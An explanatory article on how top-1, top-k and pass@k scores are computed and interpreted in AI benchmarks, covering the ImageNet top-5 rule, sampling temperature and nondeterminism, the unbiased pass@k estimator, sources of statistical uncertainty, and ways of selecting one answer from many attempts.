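# Interpreting top-1 and top-k accuracy in AI capability benchmarks

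## What top-1 and top-k scores are

Top-1 and top-k accuracy are scoring rules for benchmarks, which are standardized tests for comparing AI models. Top-1 accuracy is the share of problems a model gets right when it is allowed one answer per problem. Top-k accuracy is the share for which at least one of k answers is right, so a top-5 score allows five answers. Both terms became common in image classification, where they had a narrow and fairly clear meaning. Researchers now also use them, along with a related measure called pass@k, for models that write text and code, and their meaning has shifted.

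A benchmark consists of a set of problems, a model that attempts them, a grader and an averaging rule. An attempt is one complete output for one problem. The grader marks it right or wrong, usually by comparing it with a reference answer or, for code, by running it against tests. The averaging rule then combines thousands of marks into one headline figure, such as "84%", which is often reported without the number of attempts used to produce it.

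### ImageNet's five guesses

ImageNet is a large database of labeled photographs. From 2010, its creators ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The rules of the first contest let a program return up to five categories for each photograph, in descending order of confidence (ImageNet, 2010). If any of them matched the photograph's label, the photograph counted as correctly classified.

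The ImageNet challenge allowed five guesses because each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that labeling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much. In their example, a photograph labeled "strawberry" also contains an apple. A program that answers "apple" is correct about the photograph but doesn't match the label. Nothing in the picture shows which fruit the annotators recorded, but with five guesses the program can name both.

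In symbols, let image i have the label C<sub>i</sub>, and let the program return the labels c<sub>i1</sub> to c<sub>i5</sub>. Set d<sub>ij</sub> to 0 if guess j matches C<sub>i</sub> and to 1 if it does not. Over N images, the top-5 error is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d_{ij}$$

The error for an image is the minimum over its five guesses, so one match makes it zero. Top-1 error uses only c<sub>i1</sub>, the most confident guess. In both cases, accuracy is one minus the error.

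Russakovsky and colleagues found that top-1 and top-5 accuracy ranked the contest entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organizers used top-5 alone. The two rankings can differ, however. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) lists the image classifier Inception v3 slightly ahead of VGG-13 on top-1 accuracy (69.54% against 69.43%) but slightly behind on top-5 (88.65% against 89.03%). Reversals like this are small, and the gap between a single network's top-1 and top-5 scores is much larger. In the same list, AlexNet, the 2012 winner, has 56.52% top-1 and 79.07% top-5 accuracy, and the much later EfficientNet-B7 has 84.58% and 97.00%. Allowing four extra guesses removes about half of AlexNet's errors and four-fifths of EfficientNet-B7's.

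Some of those errors were strawberry-and-apple cases. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a 2015 paper on a system with a top-5 error of 4.94%, describes a "horse-cart" photograph that also showed a mini-bus, which was among the system's other guesses. Tsipras and colleagues had people relabel 10,000 ImageNet photographs and found that more than a fifth showed objects from at least two categories. Top-1 accuracy on those photographs was roughly 10% lower for every model they tested, but the drop almost disappeared when they accepted the label of any object in the picture.

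They then looked at the photographs where a model's first guess was marked wrong but one of its next four was marked right, which top-5 scoring counts as correct. For the more recent models, the first guess named a different object that was actually in the photograph in only about 20% of these cases. The original rationale for top-5 is therefore sound, but it covers only a minority of the wrong first guesses that top-5 scoring excuses. Many of the rest are likely to be plain errors, such as mistaking one breed of terrier for another.

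Better labels are a more direct remedy than extra guesses. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most common metric in visual recognition, and that most researchers still compute it with the labels from 2012. They relabeled the validation images and found that about 12% of the old labels were wrong, a third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. With the new labels, which allow any valid answer, top-1 accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained classifiers and by 5–6% for language models that can read images. Part of the apparent model error had been false rejects, which are correct answers marked wrong.

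### Why the same prompt gets different answers

An image classifier scores all 1,000 categories in one computation, and sorting the scores gives the ranked list. A language model has no such list of possible answers. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe how the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, a formula converts the scores into probabilities, a procedure called the decoder picks one token, and the model starts again with that token added to the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible 20-token continuations, which is too many to rank.

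The decoder can take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw a token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Temperature is the setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. If token i has the score z<sub>i</sub>, its probability at temperature T is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a customer-service system chooses among four next steps with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

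| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Temperature never changes the order of the options, but it changes how often the decoder picks a token other than the most likely one. In the table, this happens about one time in eight at the lowest temperature and more than half the time at the highest. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different choice early in an attempt at a math problem can lead to a different solution path and a different answer.

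Output often varies between runs even at temperature zero, where decoders switch to the greedy rule and should produce the same text every time. For Thinking Machines' September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He gave a large open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further splits followed. Horace He attributes the variation to batching. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how many other people are using the server. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a very slightly different sum. When two tokens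 are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares benchmark scores from greedy runs under different hardware and batch settings. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, had a standard deviation of up to 8.39 percentage points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, no model in the same comparison had a standard deviation above 1.6 points. A lead of three or four points on a very short benchmark may therefore come only from differences in hardware and batch settings, even if both developers report greedy decoding.

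Evaluators cannot always choose greedy decoding. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, the company's interface returns an error if a user sets the temperature to anything but its default. The top-1 score for such a model can vary from run to run, so it is sensible to run the benchmark several times and report the average.

### From ranked lists to repeated attempts

Because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways, a benchmark can let it try more than once. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, averaged over problems; the next section gives the formula. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs. Codex wrote many separate programs for each of 164 problems, and a problem counted as solved if any of k programs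 passed its tests. They credit the measure to Kulal and colleagues (2019).

People often call this a top-k score, and the two are similar in that one success in k is enough. But ImageNet's five guesses were distinct labels from a single ranking, best guess first. Five sampled attempts may all contain the same answer, and the first is on average no better than the fifth. Temperature has no effect on a ranking, as the table above shows, but it matters a good deal for repeated attempts. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues got the best results at temperature 0.2 when k was 1 and at 0.8 when k was 100, because a more varied batch is more likely to contain a correct program.

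A ranked list also ends once it includes every possible answer, whereas repeated attempts can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing. Any program that ranks all 1,000 ImageNet categories has a top-1,000 accuracy of 100%, and any program that ranks all the options on a four-option quiz has a top-4 accuracy of 100%.

Top-5 accuracy and pass@k also differ in purpose, and this difference probably matters most for interpreting a score. ImageNet's organizers allowed five guesses to make up for incomplete labels. Chen and colleagues did not need extra attempts for this reason, because their tests were meant to pass any program that behaves correctly. Pass@k measures how often at least one of k programs is correct, but not whether anyone could pick out a correct one.

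Top-k scores are easily confused with top-k sampling, a decoder setting unrelated to scoring. At each step, the decoder keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from them. In the customer-service example at temperature 1, top-k sampling with k = 2 would leave "look up order" at about 76% and "escalate" at about 24%, and the other two steps could never occur. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used the method with k = 10 to keep very unlikely words out of machine-written stories. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, objected that no fixed k suits every context, since sometimes hundreds of next words are reasonable and sometimes only one or two. They proposed keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total p, a method called top-p or nucleus sampling.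 Codex's pass@100 results involve 100 attempts generated with top-p sampling, not top-k sampling. A line such as "top_k = 40" in a list of test settings describes how the model wrote each attempt, not how many attempts there were.

### Four questions to ask of any score

To interpret a benchmark score, a reader needs to know how many attempts the model made, who selected among them, what counted as correct, and how the evaluators averaged the results.

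The number of attempts is easy to confuse with the method of selecting among them. Chen and colleagues report three figures for Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training. With one attempt per problem, it solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 44.5% when the researchers submitted only the attempt that was most probable under the model (by average log-probability per token), and 77.5% when they gave credit for any attempt that passed the tests. The difference between the last two figures comes entirely from selection. The 44.5% relies on a selector, a rule for choosing one answer without seeing the hidden grader. The 77.5% relies on oracle selection, which uses the hidden grader to choose the answer, and a user would not normally have that help.

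ImageNet's labels show why it matters what a benchmark counts as correct. How the benchmark averages its results also matters, and gets too little attention. Suppose a benchmark has 900 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Its score is 82% if every problem counts equally and 50% if each group does. Programming benchmarks can also count either solved problems or passed test cases. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) reports both.

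An invented problem shows how far apart the rules can be. A model has to say how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The right answer is 24. In five attempts the model answers 24, 6, 6, 24 and 6. (The 6 is a natural slip: 360 is 2<sup>3</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5, and the model has multiplied the exponents without first adding one to each.)

| Rule | What decides the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
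| One attempt, averaged over the five | Two of the five attempts are right | 0.4 |
| Any of five, by oracle selection | At least one attempt is right | 1 |
| Majority vote | The most common answer is 6 | 0 |

Every row uses the same five answers. On this evidence, someone who asks once will get the right answer two times in five. Someone who can check each candidate will find the right answer, 24, while someone who trusts the vote will get 6. Pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed, would also give 0.

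The grader also affects these scores. If the fourth attempt had read "twenty-four" and the grader accepted only digits, the single-attempt score would fall to 0.2, while the any-of-five score would stay at 1. A false accept, where the grader passes a wrong answer, can raise scores instead. If all five attempts had been wrong, one false accept would have raised the single-attempt score from 0 to 0.2 and the any-of-five score from 0 to 1.

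## How pass@k is computed

Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. Pass@k is the average of this probability of success over all the problems in a benchmark. Since p is unknown, an evaluator has to estimate pass@k from n attempts at each problem, c of which passed the tests.

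### From n attempts to an estimate

Chen and colleagues advise against the obvious method, which is to make exactly k attempts at each problem and give credit if any of them passes, because the score can vary a lot from run to run. For a problem with p = 0.2 and k = 5, the true chance of at least one success is 67.2%, but five attempts can only produce a score of 0 or 100%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Over a benchmark of 164 such problems, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the final score is about 3.7 points. A difference of that size could easily matter when comparing models. With 200 attempts per problem, all used in the estimate, the standard deviation drops to just under half a point.

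Using all the attempts takes a little combinatorics. Imagine writing the n results on cards, shuffling them and dealing a hand of k. The number of possible hands is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), and C(n − c, k) of those hands contain only failures. The estimate for the problem is the share of hands with at least one success, which gives the formula that Chen and colleagues introduced:

$$1-\frac{C(n-c,\,k)}{C(n,\,k)}$$

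The benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over all its problems. With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the success rate. If a problem has fewer than k failures, every set of k samples includes a success, so the estimate is 1.

For n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 possible sets of five samples, of which 56 contain only failures. That is 22.2%, so the estimate is 77.8%. Drawing the samples one at a time gives the same probability of five failures, 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6. Software normally multiplies fractions this way because binomial coefficients become unmanageably large, with C(200, 100) reaching 59 digits.

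The formula is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true pass@k over many repetitions of the whole evaluation. Any k of the sampled attempts are independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The formula averages over every possible choice of k attempts, and averaging quantities with the same expected value leaves that value unchanged.

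A simpler formula replaces p with the observed success rate c/n and computes 1 − (1 − c/n)<sup>k</sup>. For two successes in ten attempts, with k = 5, it gives 67.2%, about ten points below the other estimate. This formula in effect returns each card to the deck before dealing the next, so the same failure can turn up twice in one hand, which would not happen with five new attempts.

The 67.2% answer is exactly right for p = 0.2, but it is called biased because an evaluator who sees two successes in ten attempts does not know that p is 0.2, and the same problem could have produced a different count. The table lists the results for every count that ten attempts at such a problem can produce.

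| Successes in 10 attempts | How often | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.8% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 99.6–100% | 96.9–100% |
| Weighted average | | 67.2% | 59.4% |

The shortcut is almost eight points too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> flattens as p rises, so an unlucky count lowers the estimate more than an equally lucky one raises it. More attempts reduce the bias. With 50 attempts instead of ten, the shortcut averages 65.6%, so a model would appear to gain six points just because someone sampled it more. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k.

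The unbiased formula works only when k is no larger than n, the number of attempts at each problem. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each of the 164 problems in their own benchmark and reported pass@k up to k = 100. They sampled 1,000 programs per problem to report pass@1,000 on APPS, a harder programming benchmark. Estimating pass@k for k in the thousands requires either thousands of attempts per problem or an assumption about how pass@k changes with k.

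### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

Chen and colleagues print three of the hand-written Python exercises from their benchmark, HumanEval, together with the single-attempt success rates of Codex-12B, the version with 12 billion parameters. One exercise is to add 1 to every number in a list (success rate 0.9). Another is to add up the odd numbers that stand in even positions (0.17). The hardest is to undo a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three (0.005). Putting these rates into 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> gives the following:

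| Exercise | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to each number | 90.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Sum odd numbers in even positions | 17.0% | 84.5% | 100.0% |
| Undo the cipher | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| Average | 35.8% | 63.1% | 79.8% |

The average rises by 27.3 points between k = 1 and k = 10, and the odd-number exercise accounts for 22.5 of them. The list exercise had little room to improve, and ten attempts are far too few for the cipher. Between k = 10 and k = 100 the average rises by another 16.7 points, of which 11.5 come from the cipher. Each stretch of a pass@k curve therefore reflects the problems with success rates somewhere around 1/k.

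Pass@1 alone cannot predict pass@k, because pass@k also depends on how success rates are spread over the problems. A model that solves every problem 35.8% of the time would have a pass@10 of 98.8%. A model that always solves 35.8% of the problems and never solves the rest would have a pass@10 of 35.8%, and the same pass@1,000. Both would have the same pass@1 as Codex-12B on the three exercises, where its pass@10 is 63.1%. For the same reason, evaluators have to compute pass@k for each problem and then average the results, instead of applying the formula to the average success rate.

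Current models can have similar pass@1 scores but very different pass@20 scores. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. At k = 1, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3% and Kimi-K3 scored 57.4%. At k = 20, they scored 71.0% and 93.9%, because GPT-6 Astra failed all 20 attempts on 147 tasks and Kimi-K3 did so on only 31. A buyer who looked only at pass@1 would miss that Kimi-K3 gains far more from retries.

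Across all of HumanEval, Codex-12B scored 28.8% at k = 1, 46.8% at k = 10 and 72.3% at k = 100. (The paper's abstract gives 70.2% for 100 attempts.) If every exercise had been equally hard for the model, a pass@1 of 28.8% would have implied a pass@10 of about 97%. The actual figure was less than half that, so the exercises must have varied widely in difficulty for Codex.

Those results date from 2021, and that spread has since mostly disappeared. Li and colleagues also ran eight recent models on HumanEval+, which adds more tests to those in the original exercises. With one attempt, the models scored between 90.7% (o3-pro) and 95.2% (Claude Opus 5). Even o3-pro solved more of the exercises in one attempt than Codex-12B did in 100, despite the stricter tests. Extra attempts can therefore raise scores only slightly. GPT-5.4's score rose from 93.9% at k = 1 to 97.0% at k = 5.

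### How temperature interacts with k

Success rates also depend on temperature, and the best temperature can rise with k. For the 679-million-parameter Codex model, it was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a benchmark has one easy problem and one hard one. At a low temperature, a model solves the easy problem 95% of the time but never solves the hard one, because it keeps writing the same plausible but wrong program. At a high temperature, it makes more careless mistakes and solves the easy problem only 70% of the time, but it finds the right approach to the hard one in 3% of its attempts. With a single attempt per problem, the expected score is 47.5% at the low temperature and 36.5% at the high one. With 100 attempts, the easy problem is almost certain to be solved at either setting, but the hard one has a 95% chance of being solved at the high temperature,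 which therefore scores 97.6% against 50%. Pass@k gives full credit for one success however many other attempts fail, so at large k the variety of the attempts matters more than their average quality.

Chen and colleagues therefore tuned the temperature separately for each k. For Codex-S, the version with extra training, they used temperature 0 for pass@1 and temperature 1 for pass@100. Both scores are valid, but the gap between them reflects the change in temperature as well as the 99 extra attempts. No user who runs the model at one temperature would see both scores. On APPS, they kept the temperature at 0.6 for every k and noted that a lower one could have improved pass@1. A fixed temperature makes scores at different values of k comparable, but it disadvantages the model at either low or high k.

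Low temperatures do not always give the best single-attempt accuracy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for this kind of work, solved 31.4% of tasks per attempt at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2, also a coding model, scored about the same at its recommended 0.2 (63.5%) as at 0 (63.8%). The Codex pattern comes from one family of models writing short functions, so finding the best temperature for a newer model requires testing that model.

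### Uncertainty between attempts

Pass@k scores vary slightly between repeated evaluations, even when the formula is correct. Some of the uncertainty comes from the attempts, because the same model can do better or worse on the same problems in another run. The rest comes from the choice of problems, because a different set of equally suitable problems would have produced a different score. Making more attempts per problem reduces the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

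Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation between attempts on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in real software. They tested three models in two scaffolds (a scaffold is the program that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results). They ran each combination on all 500 tasks ten times at each of two temperature settings, the recommended one and zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

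Within each of the 12 configurations, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not prevent this variation. Qwen3-32B in one of the scaffolds then averaged 22.3%, with single runs from 19.8% to 25.2%. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after a small change could have reported a five-point gain from luck alone.

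One pair of runs at temperature 0 shows how the differences arise. The task was to change how Django, a web framework, steps through numbered pages. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one planned to search for the relevant class, and the other planned to check the source code. The first went straight to a single file and later inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right location and solved the task. Because agents take so many steps, a small difference in wording can lead to larger differences than it would in a short answer.

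From these standard deviations one can work out how many runs a comparison needs. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true difference between two agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

$$\text{runs} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

At the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. A ten-point difference needs only one run, so a single run is enough to tell a weak agent from a strong one, but not to detect the gains of two or three points that often appear in announcements.

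### Uncertainty from the choice of problems

The calculation above treats the 500 tasks as fixed. It can establish that one agent is better on those tasks, which is a narrower claim than being better at fixing software. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two parts of the uncertainty. Suppose the M problems in a benchmark are a random sample from a larger population of problems, and let τ² be the variance of the true success rates across that population. With n attempts per problem, the variance of the pass@1 score is

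$$\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\text{mean of }p(1-p)}{nM}$$

The left-hand term is the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which does not depend on n. The right-hand term is the uncertainty from variation between attempts, which shrinks as n grows. Only adding more problems reduces both terms.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with a simulation of 20 attempts at each of 20 problems, with the problems' success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average score was 48.25%, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 7.3 points. An evaluator who treated the 400 attempts as 400 separate problems would have calculated a standard error of 2.5 points and overstated the precision almost threefold. For success rates drawn this way, the formula gives an expected standard error of 11.2 points with one attempt per problem, 6.8 with 20 and 6.5 with 100, and further attempts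 barely reduce it.

The same holds for much larger benchmarks. Li and colleagues report 66.5% for Claude Opus 5 on their business tasks, with a 95% interval from 62.8% to 70.2%. The interval is more than seven points wide despite over 10,000 attempts. Variation between attempts contributes a standard error of at most half a point, so nearly all of the width comes from having only 507 tasks. To compute the interval with a bootstrap, they drew 507 tasks at random from the 507, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. They repeated this many times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the scores. Each drawn task kept all 20 of its outcomes, which avoids the mistake of counting attempts as separate problems.

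HumanEval has only 164 problems, and its intervals are even wider for models that don't score close to 100%. Li and colleagues reran two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on HumanEval+ with one attempt per problem. GPT-4o-mini led by 85.4% to 84.8%, whereas GPT-4o leads by 87.2% to 83.5% on the public leaderboard. Both intervals in the rerun ran from just under 80% to just over 90%, so neither ordering is strong evidence that one model is better.

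Comparisons between two models can be much more precise than this if both attempt the same problems. Hard problems tend to be hard for both models, so subtracting one model's result from the other's on each problem largely removes the effect of which problems happened to be selected. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 hotel and travel tasks. It scored 53.4% before and 62.7% after, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points, but the standard error of the difference was only 1.1 points. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap even when one model is better, so the relevant interval for a comparison is the one around the difference.

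All of this assumes that the problems resemble a random sample, but benchmark authors seldom choose them that way. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative selection of problems. Related problems also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions that people find easy, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and its bootstrap for family-level scores resamples whole families instead of single prompts.

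### Uncertainty in pass@k itself

For k above 1, Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimate for a single problem. Write h(c) for the estimate that c successes in n attempts produce. Then the variance is

$$\sum_{c=0}^{n} h(c)^2\binom{n}{c}p^c(1-p)^{n-c}-\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]^2$$

The sum covers every possible number of correct attempts, each weighted by its probability, as in the table of ten attempts above. For that problem (p = 0.2, n = 10, k = 5), the pass@5 estimate has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, compared with 47 points for only five attempts.

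Estimates of pass@k are especially uncertain for hard problems at large k. Codex-12B's success rate on the cipher exercise was 0.005, so its true pass@100 is 39.4%. In 200 attempts, the model has a 37% chance of never succeeding, which gives an estimate of 0. It has about the same chance of succeeding exactly once, which gives an estimate of 50%. Two successes give 75%. Such exercises supply most of the rise in a pass@k curve at large k, so that part of the curve can be less certain than a smooth line makes it look.

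Evaluators don't know p, so they substitute c/n for it in the variance formula. If a model fails or passes every attempt at a problem, the formula then gives a standard error of zero, as though the success rate were known exactly. Yet a model with a 5% success rate has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The bootstrap also gives a standard error of zero when a model solves every problem, because every redrawn sample scores 100%. For that case, *Humanity's First Exam* uses the Wilson interval, which still has a sensible width at 0% and 100%. For 136 successes out of 136, it runs from about 97.3% to 100%.

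### What a report should disclose

To interpret a pass@k score, a reader needs to know n, k, the temperature and an interval. n shows whether "pass@1" is the result of one run or an average over many. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most researchers run an agent once per task, and that papers too rarely state the number of runs. A report should give the temperature for each value of k, since the evaluators may have tuned it separately. It should also say whether the interval covers only variation between attempts or also the choice of problems, which can make it several times wider.

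Li and colleagues set a good example in reporting their HumanEval+ results. They specify five attempts per problem, temperature 1.0 where the model allows it, medium reasoning effort, a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, and 95% intervals from 20,000 bootstrap samples that keep each problem's attempts together.

Publishing the number of successful attempts on each problem, or at least how many problems had each number of successes, is more useful still, because readers can then compute pass@k for any k up to n. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering for agents that operate a computer, provides these counts for three attempts per task. On its web tasks, GPT-6 Astra never succeeded on 25.0% of tasks, succeeded once on 8.3%, twice on 5.6% and all three times on 61.1%. For k = 1, each task counts as the fraction of its attempts that succeeded, so pass@1 is 67.6%. For k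 = 2, a task with one success counts as two-thirds, because two of the three possible pairs of attempts include that success, and tasks with two or three successes count in full, so pass@2 is 72.2%. For k = 3, every task with any success counts in full, so pass@3 is 75.0%.

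## Choosing one answer from many attempts

Pass@k assumes oracle selection, meaning that a correct attempt is always chosen if there is one. Users normally can't choose this reliably, so the accuracy they get also depends on how they or the system choose among the attempts. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) distinguishes generation, which determines the available solutions, from verification, which determines the one the user receives.

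No selector can return a correct answer that none of the attempts contains, so pass@k is an upper limit on what selection can achieve. One way to judge a selector is by how far it gets from a random pick towards that limit:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{selector's accuracy}-\text{pass@1}}{\text{pass@}k-\text{pass@1}}$$

A random pick scores 0 and the oracle scores 1. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) uses the same formula, but with a majority vote as the baseline instead of a random pick.

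### Ranking by the model's own probabilities

The selector that needs the least extra compute reuses probabilities that the model already calculates. Each token in an attempt had some probability when the decoder picked it, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole attempt. Chen and colleagues tried this with autocomplete in mind, where a programmer wants a single suggestion and nobody has written any tests yet.

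Choosing the attempt with the highest total log-probability could do slightly worse than choosing at random, probably because the total penalizes length. Log-probabilities are never positive, so extra tokens can't raise the total, and a short incorrect program can score higher than a longer correct one. A program of 20 tokens that average −0.2 has a total of −4, while one of 60 tokens that average −0.1 has a total of −6, even though the model was more confident per token in the longer program. Dividing the total by the number of tokens removes this penalty, and choosing by the resulting mean did better than choosing at random.

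Mean log-probability was still a weak guide. Using it to choose among 100 attempts per problem, Codex-S scored 44.5% on HumanEval, against 77.5% with oracle selection. A random attempt at temperature 0.8 passed 32.2% of the time, so the ranking recovered only about 27% of the possible gain. (The 37.7% usually quoted for a single attempt apparently comes from temperature 0.) Chen and colleagues also trained a model, Codex-D, to write descriptions of programs, and chose the program from which Codex-D was most likely to reproduce the original task description. That beat a random pick but did worse than mean log-probability.

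### Filtering with public tests

Programming contests usually print a few sample inputs with the correct outputs in the problem statement. A program that fails these examples is almost certainly wrong, so a system can discard it without seeing the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues did this on APPS. From their 1,000 Codex-12B programs per problem, they kept those that passed the three public examples and calculated how often a single one of the kept programs would pass the hidden tests. They call this filtered pass@1.

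| Codex-12B on APPS | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Pass@100 | 20.20% | 2.04% | 1.05% |
| Pass@1,000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |
| Filtered pass@1 | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |
| Share recovered by filtering | 89% | 70% | 94% |

At every level, one filtered submission did better than 100 unfiltered ones. On introductory problems, 4.14% and 22.78% are both top-1 accuracies in the sense that the grader sees one answer per problem. Both come from the same model, but the higher one required 999 extra attempts and three worked examples.

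Filtering can also lower the score. DeepMind later tested a small version of AlphaCode on introductory APPS problems. It solved 17.67% of them with five unfiltered submissions, but only 14.36% with five submissions filtered from 1,000 attempts. The filter probably rejected some programs that would have passed the hidden tests. With 50,000 attempts to filter, the score rose to 20.36%.

### AlphaCode's ten submissions

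AlphaCode was built for programming contests, which allow several submissions but penalize wrong ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) therefore scores it by n@k, the share of problems solved when the system makes k attempts and submits n of them to the hidden tests. The paper's main measure is 10@k. The system may choose its ten submissions using only information a human contestant would have. Pass@k is the special case k@k, in which the system submits every attempt.

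AlphaCode made up to a million attempts per problem, half in Python and half in C++, and selected from them in two steps. It first ran every program on the public examples, which eliminated more than 99% of them. For about one problem in ten, no program passed. For many others, thousands passed, but many of these were the same solution written differently, so a random choice would have wasted submissions on duplicates.

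The second step grouped the programs by behavior. A separate model wrote 50 new test inputs for each problem, and AlphaCode put programs that produced the same outputs into one cluster. It then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. This method doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. Correct programs often form a large cluster because they tend to agree, while incorrect programs can be wrong in many ways.

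The table gives 10@k for the largest model, with 41 billion parameters, on the validation problems.

| Attempts per problem | Filtering only | Filtering and clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

100,000 attempts with clustering did as well as a million without it. The gain was smaller on the separate test problems, where clustering raised the score for 100,000 attempts from 27.7% to 29.6%.

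Li, Choi and colleagues also plotted the two extremes, random choice and oracle selection, for a model with one billion parameters. The line for random choice was flat, since ten programs drawn at random from a million are no better than the first ten. Filtering raised the score to 24.2% at a million attempts, and clustering raised it to 28.4%. Oracle selection scored far higher than both, so for many problems the model had written correct programs but none of its ten submissions was correct.

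In ten simulated contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% with at most ten submissions per problem. Without that limit, it ranked in the top 48.8%, but needed an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, compared with 2.4 with the limit.

### Majority votes and reward models

Most questions don't come with example tests. If the answer is short, such as a number, a system can use a majority vote, which picks the most common answer even if fewer than half the attempts gave it. Researchers also call this consensus or self-consistency. A system can also use a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers, either to pick the highest-scoring attempt or to weight the votes.

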